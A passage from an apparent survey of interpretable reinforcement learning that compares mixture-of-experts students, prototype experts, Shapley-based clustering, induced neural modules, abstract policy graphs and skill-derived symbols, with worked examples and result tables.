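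The advantage of MoËT is easiest to see in a small grid. An agent starts in a random cell and must leave through an exit on the left or right side, losing 0.1 reward per move. Given the grid's walls, the best policy is to go left from any cell below the diagonal and right from any cell above it. Vasic and colleagues used this policy as the teacher.

A VIPER tree can only ask about the column or the row, so it cuts the grid into rectangles until none of them straddles the diagonal. The mixture needs one question. On the grid of 5 by 5 cells, with columns $x$ and rows $y$ numbered from 0 at the bottom left, the gate learned the line

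$$1.06x + 1.11y = 4$$

Cells just below the diagonal have $x + y = 3$, so the left-hand side is at most 3.33. Cells on the diagonal have $x + y = 4$, so it is at least 4.24. The line therefore separates the two groups, and each expert is a tree with no questions. One always returns "left" and the other always returns "right".

| Grid | VIPER tree: nodes | VIPER tree: most questions per decision | Mixture: nodes | Mixture: questions per decision |
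|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6×6 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8×8 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 10×10 | 21 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

All these policies are perfect copies. The tree grows roughly in proportion to the width of the grid, as expected from the counting argument for two measurements. The gap is smaller for someone who wants to follow one decision rather than the whole model, because that takes only five questions even on the largest grid. The example is also designed to favour the mixture. If the best boundary had run along a column, a single tree would also have needed only three nodes.

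Counting nodes treats a weighted sum as one question, however many measurements go into it. In the grid this is fair enough, because both measurements count cells and their sum has an obvious meaning (which side of the diagonal the agent is on). CartPole is a harder case. There the hard mixture comes down to one formula, and the policy pushes right if

$$2.18\,x + 7.22\,\dot{x} + 20.64\,\phi + 25.33\,\dot{\phi} > -1$$

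and left otherwise. Here $x$ and $\dot{x}$ are the cart's position and speed, and $\phi$ and $\dot{\phi}$ are the pole's angle and turning speed.

This is very short, but it's easy to misread because the size of a weight depends on the units. The position can contribute more to the sum than the angle, even though the weight on the angle is almost ten times larger. The game ends when the cart is 2.4 units from the centre or the pole is 12 degrees from upright. Within those limits, the position can contribute up to about 5.2, and the angle (in radians, as the task normally measures it) only about 4.3.

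The formula also doesn't give a reason in the ordinary sense. Suppose the cart is at the centre and the pole is leaning 0.05 radians to the right and not turning. If the cart is drifting left at a speed of 0.2, the sum is −0.41 and the policy pushes right. At a speed of 0.3, the sum is −1.13 and the policy pushes left, even though the pole is leaning right. A tree would at least give a list of conditions that all hold. With the formula, one can at best calculate how far each measurement would have to move to change the answer, which is useful in a different way.

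Vasic and colleagues say that interpretability was not their focus, and they did not test it on people. They suggest that a person could simulate a hard mixture whose trees are at most ten questions deep. That seems optimistic, because such a tree can have 1,024 leaves. The reader would also have to work through the gate first, which has at least 32 weights for eight experts in CartPole.

### Results on five tasks

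MoËT copied policies well. To compare it fairly with VIPER, Vasic and colleagues first let VIPER's trees grow deeper until more depth stopped helping, then compared the best models of each kind.

| Task | Teacher's return | Depth at which VIPER's trees stopped improving | Best mixtures against best VIPER trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 8 | Same return (200); fidelity over 99% against 97% |
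| Acrobot | −68.6 | 15 | Higher return and higher fidelity |
| MountainCar | −105.3 | 12 | Highest return and fidelity, though some trees offered a competitive balance of the two |
| LunarLander | 190.9 | 20 | Return over 260 against about 215; higher fidelity |
| Pong | 21 | 30 | Same return (21); higher fidelity |

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. For CartPole, the best mixtures each had two experts with no questions, while the best VIPER tree was six questions deep.

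In LunarLander both kinds of student beat their teacher, the mixture by about 70 points. Selection may explain part of this, since Vasic and colleagues trained between 10 and 70 VIPER trees for each depth and kept the best, though most of the leading models still led when they ran them again. A student that lands much better than its teacher must act differently from it in at least some states that matter. The higher score is welcome to someone who wants a good, checkable controller, but it is also a reason for caution in using the student to explain why the original network lands as it does.

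### Experts built from visited states

Another option is to train the readable parts directly instead of having them copy a network. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) argue for this because a simple student may need a different strategy from its teacher. If a network makes an agent run, the best policy with only a few parts might make it crawl, and imitating the network would never find that policy. The argument is sound for building agents, but not for explaining an existing network.

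Akrour and colleagues' agents control simulated robots, whose actions are continuous (how hard to turn each joint) and so don't fit the yes-or-no leaves of a tree. Each expert consists of one action and a prototype, which is a state the robot has been in. The policy is roughly a list of rules of the form "if the state is close to this prototype, do this action". Akrour and colleagues compare it to a published guide to the Rubik's cube, in which you look up your position and make the move given there.

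In practice the experts blend. Expert $k$ has a prototype $s_k$, an action $a_k$ and a learned weight $c_k$, and the policy's average action is

$$\mu(s) = \frac{\sum_k w_k(s)\,a_k}{1 + \sum_k w_k(s)}, \qquad w_k(s) = c_k \exp\left(-\tau \lVert s - s_k \rVert^2\right)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly an expert's influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action, which is to apply no force. If two experts have $w$ values of 3 and 1, the robot combines 60 per cent of the first expert's action with 20 per cent of the second's, and the remaining 20 per cent goes to the default. The default takes over when the state is far from every prototype, so a reader can tell from a large default share that the robot is in an unfamiliar state.

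Training also alternates between rounds of gradient steps, which adjust the actions and weights, and rounds of random search, which replace prototypes with recently visited states. The search favors sets of prototypes where most states are close to one prototype and far from the rest. It rejects any replacement that would change the policy too much at once.

Akrour and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, in which gradient steps move the prototypes too. With extra pressure to keep exploring, at least one of the two standard training algorithms they used (PPO and TRPO) beat their own method on each walking task. But some of the prototypes were no longer states that a robot could be in, with limbs passing through each other and bodies in unnatural positions. They could not relate these experts to the way the robot moved. Restricting the prototypes to visited states therefore lowers performance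 but makes the experts easier to interpret.

The other drawback is that limiting the number of parts can hurt performance. Akrour and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks, running each 25 times. With the most experts they allowed (20 or 40, depending on the task), it beat neural policies trained with PPO on five tasks and those trained with TRPO on two. With the fewest (5 or 10), which would give the policies a person would want to read, it lost to both on all seven. Still, ten experts were enough for a four-legged robot with a 28-number state to walk, using 378 parameters compared with the neural policy's 6,544. Even with 40 experts, a two-legged robot learned only to stay upright, not to walk.

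The parts, or experts, were quite easy to name. To inspect an expert, Akrour and colleagues put the robot in that expert's prototype state, applied the expert's action for five time steps and watched. For a one-legged hopping robot, one expert pushed off, another turned the ankle to level the foot, and a third handled the landing, in a repeating cycle. For a two-legged running robot, four experts extended the legs in turn to push off and then to land.

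These accounts cover only three or four of each robot's ten experts, which Akrour and colleagues picked by hand because they were the most active or overlapped least with others. Robots trained with so few experts from the start could not walk. The other experts may have been needed only for learning, or they may still do something in unusual states, such as recovering from a stumble. It is also unclear whether people who hadn't designed the method would choose the same names.

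The definition of "close" is another weak point. It means the straight-line distance between lists of numbers, which adds differences in joint angles to differences in speed. Akrour and colleagues accept that this would not work for images, because two similar screens can call for opposite actions.

### Grouping states by what moved the policy

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* explains agents that have already been trained. It groups states by which features led the policy to choose its action, so two states that look different can be in the same group.

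The measure of a push is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the $n$ features of a state. Let $v(C)$ be the policy's average output when only the features in the set $C$ are known and the rest vary as they do in play. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \Big( v(B_\sigma + i) - v(B_\sigma) \Big)$$

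The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\sigma$ in which the features could become known one at a time. $B_\sigma$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in $\sigma$, and $B_\sigma + i$ adds feature $i$ to that set. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from learning feature $i$. Suppose a policy has two features and pushes right with probability 0.5 when we know neither, 0.7 when we know only the lean, 0.5 when we know only the speed and 0.9 when we know both. Learning the lean raises the probability by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The value for speed is 0.1. The two values add up to 0.4, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

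A Shapley value explains one decision. To get from there to a model of the whole policy, the method works as follows:

1. A neural network compresses each Atari screen into 16 numbers, which serve as the features.
2. The agent plays 1,000 games, and each state gets a list of 16 Shapley values.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into as many groups as there are actions.
4. For each pair of groups, the method finds the state whose list is most nearly the same distance from both centres. This state should lie near a boundary between two actions.
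5. It asks the agent what it does in each of these states, and fits a decision tree or a regression to the answers.

Li, Siddique and Cao's original SILVER didn't include the question in step 5. It was built for agents with two actions, where a state between the two groups could hardly belong anywhere else. With nine actions, a state can be near several groups at once, so distance isn't enough to determine where it belongs, and the agent's answer is needed.

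The researchers tested the method on agents trained in three ways to play two games. The table compares the surrogates' returns with those of the original agents.

| Training algorithm | MsPacman (9 actions) | RoadRunner (18 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | All slightly lower; logistic regression beat the tree | Tree slightly higher |
| A2C | All slightly lower | Tree slightly higher; logistic regression about equal |
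| PPO | Tree slightly higher; both regressions clearly lower | All lower, by similar amounts |

Linear regression was usually the weakest because it treats action numbers as ordered, and joystick moves have no natural order. It predicts a number and rounds down, so a result of 6.37 means action 6. But there is no reason why action 6 should lie between actions 5 and 7.

The trees did surprisingly well given how little data they were fitted to. Each surrogate was fitted to one labelled state per pair of actions, which makes 36 states for MsPacman's nine actions and 153 for RoadRunner's 18. A labelled state shows what the agent does there, but not where it switches to another action. The logistic regression for the PPO agent in MsPacman has scores for only four of the nine actions, and the one for the A2C agent in RoadRunner has scores for only five of the 18. Either these agents hardly used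 the other actions, or the chosen states missed them. If the agents relied on so few actions, matching their returns was easier than the size of the games suggests.

The RoadRunner tree that outscored its DQN teacher also had low fidelity, so it often plays well by choosing different actions from the DQN.

The parts also have no meaning that a reader could use. In the PPO agent's MsPacman tree, which the researchers also tried out on 30 people, the top question is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Nobody knows whether feature 12 stands for a ghost, a pellet or some mixture. The researchers acknowledge this and hope that models trained on both images and text will supply meaningful features.

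### Dividing the network itself

These methods all divide up states, whereas Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, divide up the network's neurons and connections. They train an ordinary network from scratch in a way that makes it split into separate modules.

The pressure comes from a penalty on long connections. Soligo and colleagues place each neuron at a point on a plane, with layers as rows, and add to the training loss the cost

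$$L = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\left((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\right)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is its length, $d_s$ is a constant (0.95 in the experiments) and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Connections range in length from 1, straight to the next row, to about 1.41, right across it. With a weight of 1, the straight connection costs 0.05 and the longest one costs 0.38, nearly eight times as much. The logarithm discourages many weak connections. With $d_{ij} - d_s$ set to 1 for simplicity, two weights of 1 cost 1.39 and a single weight of 2 costs 1.10.

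The method also periodically swaps neurons within a row if that lowers the penalty. Swapping leaves the network's computation unchanged but can shorten important connections. Near the end of training, the method deletes negligible connections and neurons, then trains the rest without the penalty.

The tests used small grids in which the agent received the relative positions of objects, not pixels. It had to reach the correct one of two keys, or reach a goal while dodging three moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions. As the penalty rose, the networks split by direction of movement. Horizontal positions fed the left and right actions, vertical positions fed up and down, and there were few connections between the two parts.

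Modules in a large network can't be found by eye, so Soligo and colleagues adapted the Louvain algorithm, which finds groups of nodes that are more densely connected to each other than expected by chance. The standard version tends to cut a module in two between layers and works poorly when input neurons connect to everything. The adapted version sets the input neurons aside, groups the rest, and attaches each input to the group it is most strongly connected to. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this improves a score. The score combines isolation, which is the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it, with how well the grouping matches a separate one based on which neurons are active together. At a moderate penalty, the changes raised average isolation from 0.70 to 0.92 and the match from 0.28 to 0.57, where 1 would be perfect.

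To find out what a module does, Soligo and colleagues either disabled it by setting all its parameters to −50 or reversed the sign of every parameter. They then let the agent play 10,000 episodes. The table shows the results for one network from the key task, where the return is the share of episodes in which the agent succeeds.

| Change | Moves up or down | Moves left or right | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
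| None | 51% | 49% | 0.94 |
| Up-and-down module disabled | 2% | 98% | 0.35 |
| Left-and-right module disabled | 97% | 3% | 0.39 |
| Up-and-down module reversed | 99% | 1% | 0.14 |
| Left-and-right module reversed | 1% | 99% | 0.08 |

This is better evidence than a plausible label, because the label is used to predict what will happen and the prediction could fail. But a module that spans the network includes the connections leading into its own actions, so setting them all to −50 will tend to suppress those actions whatever the module computes. The disabling test therefore shows which actions a module controls, but much less about how it selects between them.

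Soligo and colleagues also report that, in the obstacle tasks, disabling a module did not increase the proportion of moves that ended in failure, and they conclude that the remaining modules could still make decisions. But in the three-dimensional example, the agent failed in 23 per cent of episodes with all three modules and in 47 to 60 per cent after losing one. Failures per move stayed low partly because the damaged agent made many more moves per episode.

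By the point where modules appeared, return had fallen by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key task. The networks also shrank by about 90 per cent or more. As the penalty rose further, they responded more to the goal and less to the obstacles, so the penalty changed the agents' behaviour as well as their structure. A weaker penalty preserves more of the return but separates the modules less clearly. In a key-task network with a return of 0.99, disabling the module for left and right moves reduced those moves only from 50 to 28 per cent.

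In Pong, where the paddle moves along one line, the network formed a single module, but the penalty still cut it from 435 parameters to as few as 37 with a perfect score. The remaining connections included strong ones from the opponent's position, so a small, sparse network was enough to reveal the same shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had found with SCoBots.

### Would a person have chosen these parts?

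"Part" means something different in each method, and so does the reason for drawing a boundary in one place and not another.

| Method | Whose policy | What a part is | What sets its boundary | Names available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoËT | An existing agent's | A region with its own small tree | Which tree predicts the teacher best | A side of the diagonal in the grid; only "push left" and "push right" in CartPole |
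| Mixture of interpretable experts | A new agent's | A visited state with one action | Distance from that state | Pushing off, levelling the foot, landing |
| SILVER with RL-guided labelling | An existing agent's | States in which the same features pushed the policy | Similarity of Shapley values | None, because the features have no names |
| Functional modules | A new agent's | Neurons and their connections | The cost of long connections | Up and down, left and right |

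The clearest names come from the two methods that build new agents, probably because a designer who controls training can make the parts recognisable by requiring real postures or supplying object positions as input. Someone explaining a finished network can't do this.

Even the good names describe movements rather than purposes. Someone watching the obstacle task would say that the agent is dodging or heading for the goal. Both can require moving up, so the up-and-down module contributes to both, and neither purpose has its own module. In the key task, both modules needed the information about which key was the target, so they used it however strong the penalty became.

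Understanding each part also doesn't explain why the agent followed one part over another. A network with separate modules for up and left still compares their outputs before the agent moves, so neither module alone explains why it moved up and not left. In some of the key-task networks, one action lost all its connections and belonged to no module, but the agent could still choose it when the other three scored low enough. The same problem applies to MoËT's gate and the blend of experts, because the explanation of a choice lies partly in the weights that combine the parts.

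The hopping robot is the most convincing example of a policy with parts that a person would name, though the names depend a good deal on timing. "Pushing off", "levelling the foot" and "landing" make sense as names because the movements follow one another in a cycle. Akrour and colleagues saw that order when they plotted which experts were active during a run, but the policy itself contains only postures and actions.

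## Can behaviour over time be summarised as a graph of abstract states?

A policy only gives an action for the current state, so the hopping robot's policy doesn't describe the order of its movements. What happens next also depends on the environment. Someone who knows the rule "if oxygen is low, go up" can't tell from it whether the submarine will surface, run into a shark or turn back for a diver.

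In a graph of abstract states, each node is a group of states, and each arrow gives the probability that the agent's next step takes it from one group to another. For DoorKey, the nodes could be "no key yet", "key in hand" and "door open". Suppose that, in recorded games, an agent without the key picks it up on 10 per cent of its steps, and an agent with the key opens the door on 20 per cent. The graph then predicts that the agent will get the key after about ten steps and open the door about five steps later. Such a graph is a Markov chain, meaning that the next node depends only on the current one, so forecasts further ahead are simple to calculate. For example, the probability that the door is open two steps after the start is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

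### Abstract policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to build these graphs automatically. It needs a finished policy that always picks the same action in a given state, the policy's value function $V$ (the return it expects from each state) and a record of steps, which can come from training. Each state has to be a list of yes-or-no features. The method then works as follows:

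1. It discards every recorded step in which the finished policy would have acted differently.
2. It groups the remaining steps by action.
3. In each group, it calculates how important each feature is to the value.
4. It finds the most important feature in any group and splits that group in two, according to whether the feature is true.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.
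6. For each group, it counts the share of steps that lead to each other group. These shares are the probabilities on the arrows.

The importance of feature $f$ in group $c$ is

$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of the group's states with the feature false and true, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of such states. Suppose a group contains the Seaquest states in which the agent goes up, and the average value is 60 with plenty of oxygen and 40 with little. If oxygen is low in half of the states, the importance is 20 × 0.5 = 10. If it is low in only 1 per cent of them, the importance falls to about 2, although the gap in value is the same. A rare condition can therefore stay buried in a group even when a lot depends on it. Topin and Veloso treat $\epsilon$ as a limit on how much changing one feature would change the expected value, but the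 formula doesn't guarantee this, because the square root is never more than a half.

Grouping states by value is also a shortcut. Topin and Veloso argue that states with similar values probably lead to similar futures, and reinforcement learning agents usually have a value function already. But an agent might go up to breathe in one state and to shoot an enemy in another, and if both states have the same expected return, the method may group them together.

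The splits do give each node an exact description, namely its action and the features that the method used to separate it from the others. The method is also fast. Every split fixes one feature within a group, so with $|F|$ features, a recorded step can go through at most $|F|$ splits. After each split the method checks up to $|F|$ features again, so the running time for $n$ recorded steps is at most of the order of

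$$|F|^2\, n$$

The time grows in proportion to the amount of data and to the square of the number of features. These growth rates don't account for the size of the graph, which in the worst case could have a node for every combination of features.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on a production task they invented, called PrereqWorld. The agent has to make a particular item, and many items need others as ingredients. In one small case, item 1 needs items 3 and 4, and making item 3 uses up an item 4, so the agent makes 4, then 3, then 4 again and finally 1. Each feature records whether the agent has a certain item, so with 15 items there are 32,768 possible states. With data from only 10 per cent of the states in which the agent could act, the method was more than 93 per cent accurate at identifying whether a feature mattered in a given state. With 80 per cent, its accuracy was 98.7 per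 cent. The graphs stayed small as the number of items rose from 5 to 30 and the number of states from 32 to about a billion, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of items.

These are good results, but the conditions were very favourable in two ways that don't apply to explaining an Atari agent. The features were already meaningful yes-or-no statements, and the policies came from value iteration, which calculates the value of every state, rather than from neural networks.

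### What grouping hides

The probabilities on the arrows are averages over different states, and may not be accurate for any of them. Suppose a Seaquest graph has a node called "heading for the surface", which combines two states that the agent enters equally often. In one, an enemy blocks the way, and the agent leaves the node with probability 0.1 at each step. In the other, the way is clear and the probability is 0.9.

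Visits last 10 steps on average in the blocked state and 1.11 in the clear state. One visit to each takes 11.11 steps and includes two exits, so counting steps gives an exit probability of 2 ÷ 11.11 = 0.18. But half the visits begin in each state, so the true probability of leaving on the first step is (0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Counting steps underestimates this probability because the blocked state accounts for half the visits but nine-tenths of the steps.

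| Step after entering the node | Exit probability in the graph | True exit probability, if the agent is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The graph gets the average length of a visit right, at about 5.6 steps, but it gives a 2 per cent chance that a visit lasts more than 20 steps, when the true figure is 6 per cent. Recording more games wouldn't help, because the graph doesn't distinguish between blocked and clear. Topin and Veloso saw errors of this kind in PrereqWorld. Their graphs consistently predicted the agent's later actions correctly when making an item always had the same effect. If ingredients sometimes survived, the predictions became steadily worse the further ahead they went, which Topin and Veloso attributed to averaging.

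A quality score can even favour the grouping of states that hides more of the agent's behaviour. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent at a traffic light. The agent can move in four directions, but only moving up has consequences: a reward at green and a penalty at red. The light is yellow 50 per cent of the time, red 45 per cent and green 5 per cent. The agent goes up at green, always goes left at yellow, and chooses at random among left, right and down at red. A graph could merge yellow with red or with green, but only the first grouping shows that the agent waits for the green light.

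A common score for such graphs is entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent's action is once we know the node, so lower is better. With these percentages, the entropy is about 1.15 bits for the graph that keeps green separate and 0.95 for the one that merges it with yellow. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give 0.89 and 0.71, which put the graphs in the same order. The merged graph is worse but scores better because green is too rare to affect the average much.

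### Clusters with sentences attached

Topin and Veloso describe each node with a list of features, which helps little if the reader doesn't know what the features mean. *CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), by McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022), labels each node with a sentence instead. It starts from at most 500 steps of the agent's play. To find clusters, it scatters artificial points evenly among the real states and grows a decision tree to tell the two apart. Regions that contain mostly real states become the nodes. Cutting the tree shorter merges neighbouring clusters, so a reader can choose a coarser or finer graph. By default, CAPS picks the tree height that minimises the sum of penalties for errors in predicted value, uncertainty about the agent's action and the number of nodes.

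People supply the predicates that CAPS uses to describe nodes, such as "the cart is moving left". CAPS includes a predicate in a node's sentence if it is true in a large enough share of the node's states. It joins predicates that exclude each other with "or", and joins others with "and" only if they are strongly correlated. The sentence for one CartPole node means roughly that the pole is standing up, the cart is moving left or right, and the cart is on the left or in the middle. This is accurate but not very informative. An older method by Hayes and Shah, which used only predicates that held in every state of a node, produced no sentence for this node.

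CAPS forms the clusters before it describes them, so a poor vocabulary can't reduce the graph's fidelity. But the sentence describing a cluster may not explain why its states were grouped together.

In MountainCar, the graph shows the car at the bottom of the valley switching between accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting. High on the left slope it stops accelerating, and its momentum carries it over the right-hand hill. The strategy is easy to follow, but the graph doesn't show why the actions at the bottom are mixed. The policy may choose at random there, or the node may combine states in which the policy does different things. Each node in Topin and Veloso's graphs has only one action, which avoids this ambiguity.

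McCalmone and colleagues measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps and averaged it over ten graphs for each method. CAPS did at least as well as Topin and Veloso's method and an earlier clustering method, except in a simple grid world, where Topin and Veloso's method could in effect memorise the agent's action in each state. But matching actions is a weaker test than predicting what happens next, and 500 steps is a small sample for estimating the probabilities on the arrows. If a node contains 20 of those steps, an estimated probability of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11.

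CAPS also highlights "critical" nodes, in which the policy is most certain of its action. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends CAPS to answer "what if" questions about these nodes. It forces the agent to take a different action in a critical node, lets it continue, and reports how long it takes to finish and how likely it is to fail. This is useful because certainty is a poor sign of importance. For example, the traffic-light agent is completely certain at yellow, where its choice makes no difference.

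### Hand-written predicates

Another approach uses the predicates to define the nodes, so two states share a node exactly when the same predicates are true in both. Every node then has a clear meaning from the start. Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, call the result a policy graph. They test it by turning it into an agent that looks up the node for its current state and picks an action with the probabilities recorded there.

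In CartPole, the agent built from the graph matched the original agent's success rate more closely than its movements. The original agent kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65 per cent of games, and the graph agent did so in 78.16 per cent. The correlation between the two agents was 0.55 for the movement of the pole but only 0.26 for the movement of the cart. The graph agent also failed more often in the early steps, which Domènech i Vila and colleagues attribute to the simplified states.

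Their main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Ten predicates describe what each cook is holding, the state of the pot, the way to each object and where the partner is. These predicates allow 37,324,800 combinations, of which the agents visited only a small fraction. The graphs still had between 202 and 8,566 nodes, far too many to read as a picture, so Domènech i Vila and colleagues wrote procedures that answer questions from the graph. For one graph, the procedure for finding when the agent uses the "interact" action returned a list of 159 states. They suggest looking for the few predicates that these states have in common, which would be much more useful.

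They also compared graphs that record only the most frequent action in each node with graphs that keep all the probabilities. Agents built from the simpler graphs beat the original agents in two kitchens but failed in a third. Keeping the probabilities gave more consistent copies, so a graph with a single action per node may be easier to read but is riskier as an explanation.

The choice of predicates could matter even more. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built graphs with and without information about the partner. The table shows how the return changed when an agent built from each graph replaced the original. The results are for a kitchen where each cook can reach only some of the equipment, so the two have to pass things across a counter.

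| Predicates in the graph | Agent trained with a partner that imitates people (original return 108) | Agent trained with another learning agent (original return 395) |
|---|---|---|
| The cook's own situation | −108 | −20 |
| Also what the partner is holding | −108 | −16 |
| Also where the partner is | +1 | −12 |
| Both facts about the partner | +9 | −20 |

Leaving out the partner's position destroyed the policy for the first agent but made little difference for the second. The second result is odd, because Domènech i Vila and colleagues had found that what appear to be the same agents needed this predicate in the same kitchen.

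Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also added goals to the graph. A person proposes a "desire", such as delivering soup, and defines it by the states in which the agent could fulfil it and the action that would do so. The agent's "intention" in state $s$ is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire $d$:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\,P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p)$$

The sum runs over all paths $p$ through the graph from $s$ to a state in which the agent could fulfil the desire, and $a_d$ is the action that fulfils it. Suppose an agent holding soup goes to the serving counter with probability 0.8 and delivers from there with probability 0.95. Otherwise it goes elsewhere, from where it eventually delivers with probability 0.5. Its intention to deliver is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The agent counts as having an intention only if this value is above a chosen threshold.

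This makes for much better explanations than a list of predicates. For example, the graph showed that one agent would deliver soup by picking it up, going right, going down and handing it over. With a threshold of 0.5, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues could use the graph to attribute an intention to the second agent in the table 77 per cent of the time, with a 91 per cent chance of fulfilment. They calculated the 91 per cent from the graph's arrows instead of counting what happened in new games, so any error from pooling states affects it too. A high chance of fulfilment is also weak evidence by itself, because even an agent that acted at random scored well on it, although it very rarely had intentions.

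### Graphs from a network's own memory

In a predicate graph, two moments are the same state if the same predicates are true, whatever happened before. A recurrent neural network can respond differently to those moments because it carries a memory, stored as a list of numbers, from each step to the next. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how Koul and colleagues turned such networks into finite-state machines. They trained small additional networks to compress each observation and each memory into a code with a limited number of values, from which the original could be reconstructed. The finite-state machine records which memory code follows each combination of memory and observation.

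The nodes here come from the network's memory, so they can separate moments that look the same but have different histories. In the "heading for the surface" example, this would help if the network remembered meeting the enemy. Saulières notes that in some environments the machines need only a small number of memory states and observations. But the codes have no names, so even a reader who can see that the behaviour follows a cycle may not know what its stages are.

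### Training an agent to fit its graph

*ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025) changes the agent so that a graph will fit it better, whereas these other methods all take the agent as it is. It trains the agent on abstracted states, then clusters those states so that each cluster corresponds to one action. For example, if a CartPole agent receives the pole's lean only to the nearest degree, it can't respond differently to 2.1 and 2.3 degrees, so a node that combines them loses nothing.

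ATA's graphs had up to 26.63 per cent higher fidelity than those of the best earlier method. Some of that gain comes from training a new agent rather than from producing a better graph of an existing one. The researchers describe the agents' rewards as competitive. However, an agent trained this way can't use distinctions that the abstraction removes, even when they would earn it more reward.

The finding that larger clusters are associated with higher fidelity led to ATA. McCalmone and colleagues had assumed nearly the opposite, that errors fall as the number of clusters grows. Both could be true, because smaller clusters can separate more kinds of behaviour, but with limited data each contains fewer examples, which makes the graph's predictions for new states less reliable.

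### Graphs with more than one level

In their 2022 survey, Milani and colleagues proposed hierarchical graphs, with subtasks at the upper level and control at the lower. For DoorKey, the upper graph might go from getting the key to opening the door to reaching the goal, and each node would contain a smaller graph of turns and moves.

None of the methods above builds an upper graph that shows how often one goal follows another. CAPS can draw the same policy at several sizes, but its coarser graphs merge similar states rather than steps towards the same subgoal. Intention-aware graphs come closest, because they add goals to a detailed graph of actions. It should be possible to add the upper graph by recording when each intention begins and ends.

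A second level would ease part of the pooling problem. In the simple DoorKey graph, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of picking up the key on every step, including the first, when the key may be five steps away. If each arrow in the upper graph stood for a completed subtask instead of a single step, the upper graph would not need to predict how long the subtask takes. It could still be wrong about the next subtask if it merged states that lead to different ones. It would also depend on where each subtask is taken to end, which is hard to decide for an ordinary network but already defined in an agent built from skills.

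## How does a symbolic plan explain an agent built from learned skills?

In an agent built from skills, each skill has its own stopping condition, so it is clear where each subtask ends, and a planner can put the skills in order before the agent moves. The planner uses a description of each skill, called an operator. An operator lists the skill's preconditions, which are predicates that must be true before it starts, and its effects, which are predicates that become true or false when it succeeds. Planning programs have used this format since STRIPS (1971).

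DoorKey needs three operators:

| Skill | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the key | None | "has the key" | Nothing |
| Open the door | "has the key", "the door is shut" | "the door is open" | "the door is shut" |
| Reach the green square | "the door is open" | "on the green square" | Nothing |

The planner can work backwards from the goal. Reaching the square requires an open door, opening the door requires the key, and getting the key requires nothing, so the plan is key, door, square. The operators give a reason for each step. For example, they show that the agent fetches the key because it can't open the door without it. In a graph of abstract states, an arrow from "no key yet" to "key in hand" shows only that the second state often follows the first.

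Each operator's preconditions should match the states in which its skill can start, and its effects should match the states in which the skill stops. If the agent had practised the door skill only close to the door, for example, the precondition "has the key" would not be enough for the skill to work, and the plan would be wrong even though it reads well.

### Which symbols does a set of skills require?

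People wrote most of the predicates in the methods described so far. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) derives them from the agent's skills instead. It defines a symbol as the name of a set of low-level states, together with a test for whether the agent is in one of them. For example, "the door is open" names the set of all images or sensor readings in which the door is open.

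Take a plan of two skills, and let $Z$ be the set of states in which the agent might begin. The agent can be sure of running the first skill only if all of $Z$ lies inside $I_1$, the set of states in which that skill can start. Running it leads to a new set of possible states, $Z_1$, and the second skill can certainly follow only if all of $Z_1$ lies inside $I_2$. The agent is therefore certain to be able to carry out the plan exactly when

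$$Z \subseteq I_1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z_1 \subseteq I_2$$

Each further skill adds one more test. Besides the starting set $Z$, the tests involve only the states in which each skill can start and the states the agent may be in after running it. Symbols for these sets are enough to check any plan. Konidaris and colleagues argue that they are also necessary, because any other correct check would have to express the same conditions.

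The skills therefore determine which symbols are needed. For example, a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock might have skills for approaching each object, picking up the key and using it. Four true-or-false symbols are then enough: near the key, next to the lock, holding the key, and lock open. The same four symbols work for a small grid, a large grid and a real robot with cameras and joints. The colour of the walls needs no symbol because no skill depends on it.

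The set of states after a skill can be arbitrarily complicated, but it stays manageable if the skill ends in much the same states wherever it began. "Walk through the door you are facing" doesn't meet this condition in a building with many doors, but the designer can split it into one skill per door.

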